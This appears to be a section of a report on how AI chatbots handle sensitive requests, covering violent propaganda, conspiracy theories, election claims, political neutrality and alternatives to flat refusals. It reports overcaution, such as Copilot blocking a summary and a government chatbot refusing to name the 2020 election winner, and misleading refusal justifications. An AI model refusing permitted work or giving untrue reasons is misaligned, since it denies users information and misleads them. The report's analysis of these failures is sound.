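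### Texts that call for violence

An accurate answer can also do harm, for instance if it is a leaflet urging people to join an armed group. The case for refusing to write a new leaflet of this kind is strong, because it would give a recruiter a text tailored to an audience and ready to send, and almost nobody needs a new one for study.

Copying an existing leaflet is different, because it gives the recruiter little he doesn't already have, while a historian may need the exact words to show how the group appealed to young men. A summary is safer still, since it can describe the appeal without reproducing the persuasive text. Translation is the hardest case, because it may be the only way for a researcher or a worried parent to read the leaflet, but it also lets the recruiter reach people who couldn't read the original.

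The assistant usually can't tell who is asking, but it can change the form of the answer. It could translate the leaflet passage by passage, with notes on what each part is meant to do, which would suit the parent but be awkward for the recruiter to distribute. It could also refuse to improve the leaflet, update its targets or adapt it for a particular town. These distinctions rest on judgment rather than data. The audits in which models refused to produce violent political material mostly tested requests for new texts, and none measured whether a refusal kept anyone from violence.

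Refusing to process any violent text would be simpler, but it would also block war reporting, court judgments and survivors' testimony. Companies would protect themselves from a rare misuse by turning away the people who most often need such material.

### Conspiracy theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven chatbots responded in late 2024 to a "casually curious" user asking about nine conspiracy theories, from the Kennedy assassination to the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. How far the chatbots pushed back varied by theory and product. The researchers think companies had focused on not seeming racist and on national traumas such as the September 11 attacks.

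A 2025 version of *Just Asking Questions* argues that bluntly shutting down such questions "may be nearly as damaging" as endorsing the theory. It bases this on research suggesting that corrections can backfire and entrench a false belief. But a refusal isn't a correction, and later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect.

The evidence for answering is better. FitzGerald and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which long conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by around 20 percent, an effect that lasted more than two months. A chatbot that refused to discuss the theory would not have had this effect. However, Costello's team had instructed the model to argue against the theory, so an ordinary assistant answering a leading question might do less good.

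Recent models seem to reject well-known election myths without being told to. In ISD's test, none of the six models affirmed more than 4 percent of the false or misleading claims it was given in English, although Meta's Muse Spark hedged on 22 percent and Gemini on 18 percent.

New rumours are more dangerous, because an assistant may find many posts that repeat one and no article that checks it. NewsGuard gave this as a reason for the chatbots' poor results in June 2025. When a rumour is only hours old, an assistant would do best to acknowledge it but decline to judge whether it is true, saying that it has found no reliable confirmation and suggesting that the user ask again later.

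### Declining to take sides

A company may reasonably prevent its assistant from recommending a candidate. Short conversations with persuasive models can shift political views, and a popular assistant has millions of conversations. Its recommendations are also harder for rivals to answer than a newspaper's public endorsement, because they are private and may differ from one user to the next.

Withholding an assistant's political opinions deprives users of little, because most political requests to Claude seek information, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. An assistant that withheld its opinions could still answer nearly all of these requests.

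The rule is hard to apply consistently. According to Bot Mutiny, four of the five chatbots NPR tested gave it lists of candidates to vote for after it pushed them. Users can also ask for something between an opinion and a fact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave an assistant an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his views. The assistant didn't have to favor a candidate, but its interpretation of the forum could have changed a vote. If it had refused, Rand would have had to watch the whole video, which most voters wouldn't do. A comparison that cites what each candidate said would let the user check the match.

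Sarah Cen, one of the researchers behind a large study of chatbots' election answers, told Fortune (2025) that an assistant could begin with a fairly generic answer and add detail as the conversation continues, because some friction is useful. This would reduce the influence of a single personalised reply, but a user in a hurry may read only the generic answer.

Declining to take sides becomes harmful if a company treats disputed facts as opinions, as when America.gov's chatbot refused to name the winner of the 2020 election.

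### Alternatives to a flat refusal

El Touny suggests that Copilot could have replaced "blocked content" with a warning about graphic material, an age check or a sentence about the sensitivity of the topic. The warning or the age check would have let her read the summary. The sentence would have explained the refusal better but still refused, since it ends "I'm unable to summarize this content".

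*Answering with context* has the most evidence behind it. Voters in Chatbot Arena marked down warnings far less than refusals, and AI-written explanations reduced belief in false election rumours in the experiment by Linegar and colleagues. The context has to come early, though. In NPR's propaganda test, Meta AI treated an invented French magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers as real and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph, by which point many readers would have stopped reading.

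*Pointing to where the text can be read* takes a company almost no effort. It works well for voting rules and for speeches that an assistant won't recite for copyright reasons. It would have been little help to El Touny, who already had both documents, and it doesn't help someone who needs a translation.

GPT-5 declined to copy Wikipedia's page on ethnic stereotypes and instead summarised it without quoting. This works well for readers who want the gist of a hateful or copyrighted text, but not for a historian studying the wording or a voter who wants to know whether a politician used a slur. The assistant should also say that it has left out the quotations, so that readers know the summary is incomplete.

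*Giving the true reason* would help users choose what to do next. Someone who knows that a violence filter stopped a request can paste in a less graphic section, and someone who knows the link failed can upload the file. In experiments, people minded a refusal somewhat less when it came with an explanation, but the experiments didn't test whether the explanation was true. Suzor warns that a model's own justification can be "highly misleading", so the reason should come from the part of the product that stopped the request. This seems feasible, because Gemini's filters already report a category or code to developers. The drawback is that people with bad intentions also learn what to change.

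*Publishing refusal data* would let outsiders see which requests from users are refused, not just how models respond to the questions auditors choose. ISD wants policymakers to encourage transparency and independent evaluation, and Suzor wants companies to disclose how they train and test their models. Some companies already publish refusal rates, but for prompts they wrote themselves. Figures from real use, broken down by subject, country and cause, would be far more informative. xAI's quick response to its SpeechMap score suggests publicity can change a company's behaviour.

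Publishing only refusal rates would reward companies whose chatbots guess. The chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit answered every prompt but repeated a third of the false claims. Companies should therefore also publish error rates for the same subjects, along with an estimate of soft refusals from a sample of conversations. Reading or classifying those conversations would cost money and raise privacy concerns.

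Suzor also proposes that companies disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably affected what a model writes. No study has tested such disclosure for assistants, and it would be difficult to do well. A government may forbid it, and informal pressure may leave no written request to count. If a company trained its model to be cautious about Thailand's king, nobody may be able to tell which of the model's refusals resulted from Thai law.

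The US Federal Trade Commission has proposed a form of compulsory disclosure. Under its draft policy, according to The New Republic, companies may be committing consumer fraud if they steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". The policy could expose a hidden instruction to favour one party, but it would also let officials decide what counts as ideological, which would give companies another reason to avoid politics.

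Even partial disclosure would rule out some explanations for a refusal like El Touny's. If Microsoft reported that no government had asked it to restrict material about Gaza, and used Copilot's message to identify the filter that stopped her request, she would know whether to complain about a policy or report a mistake.
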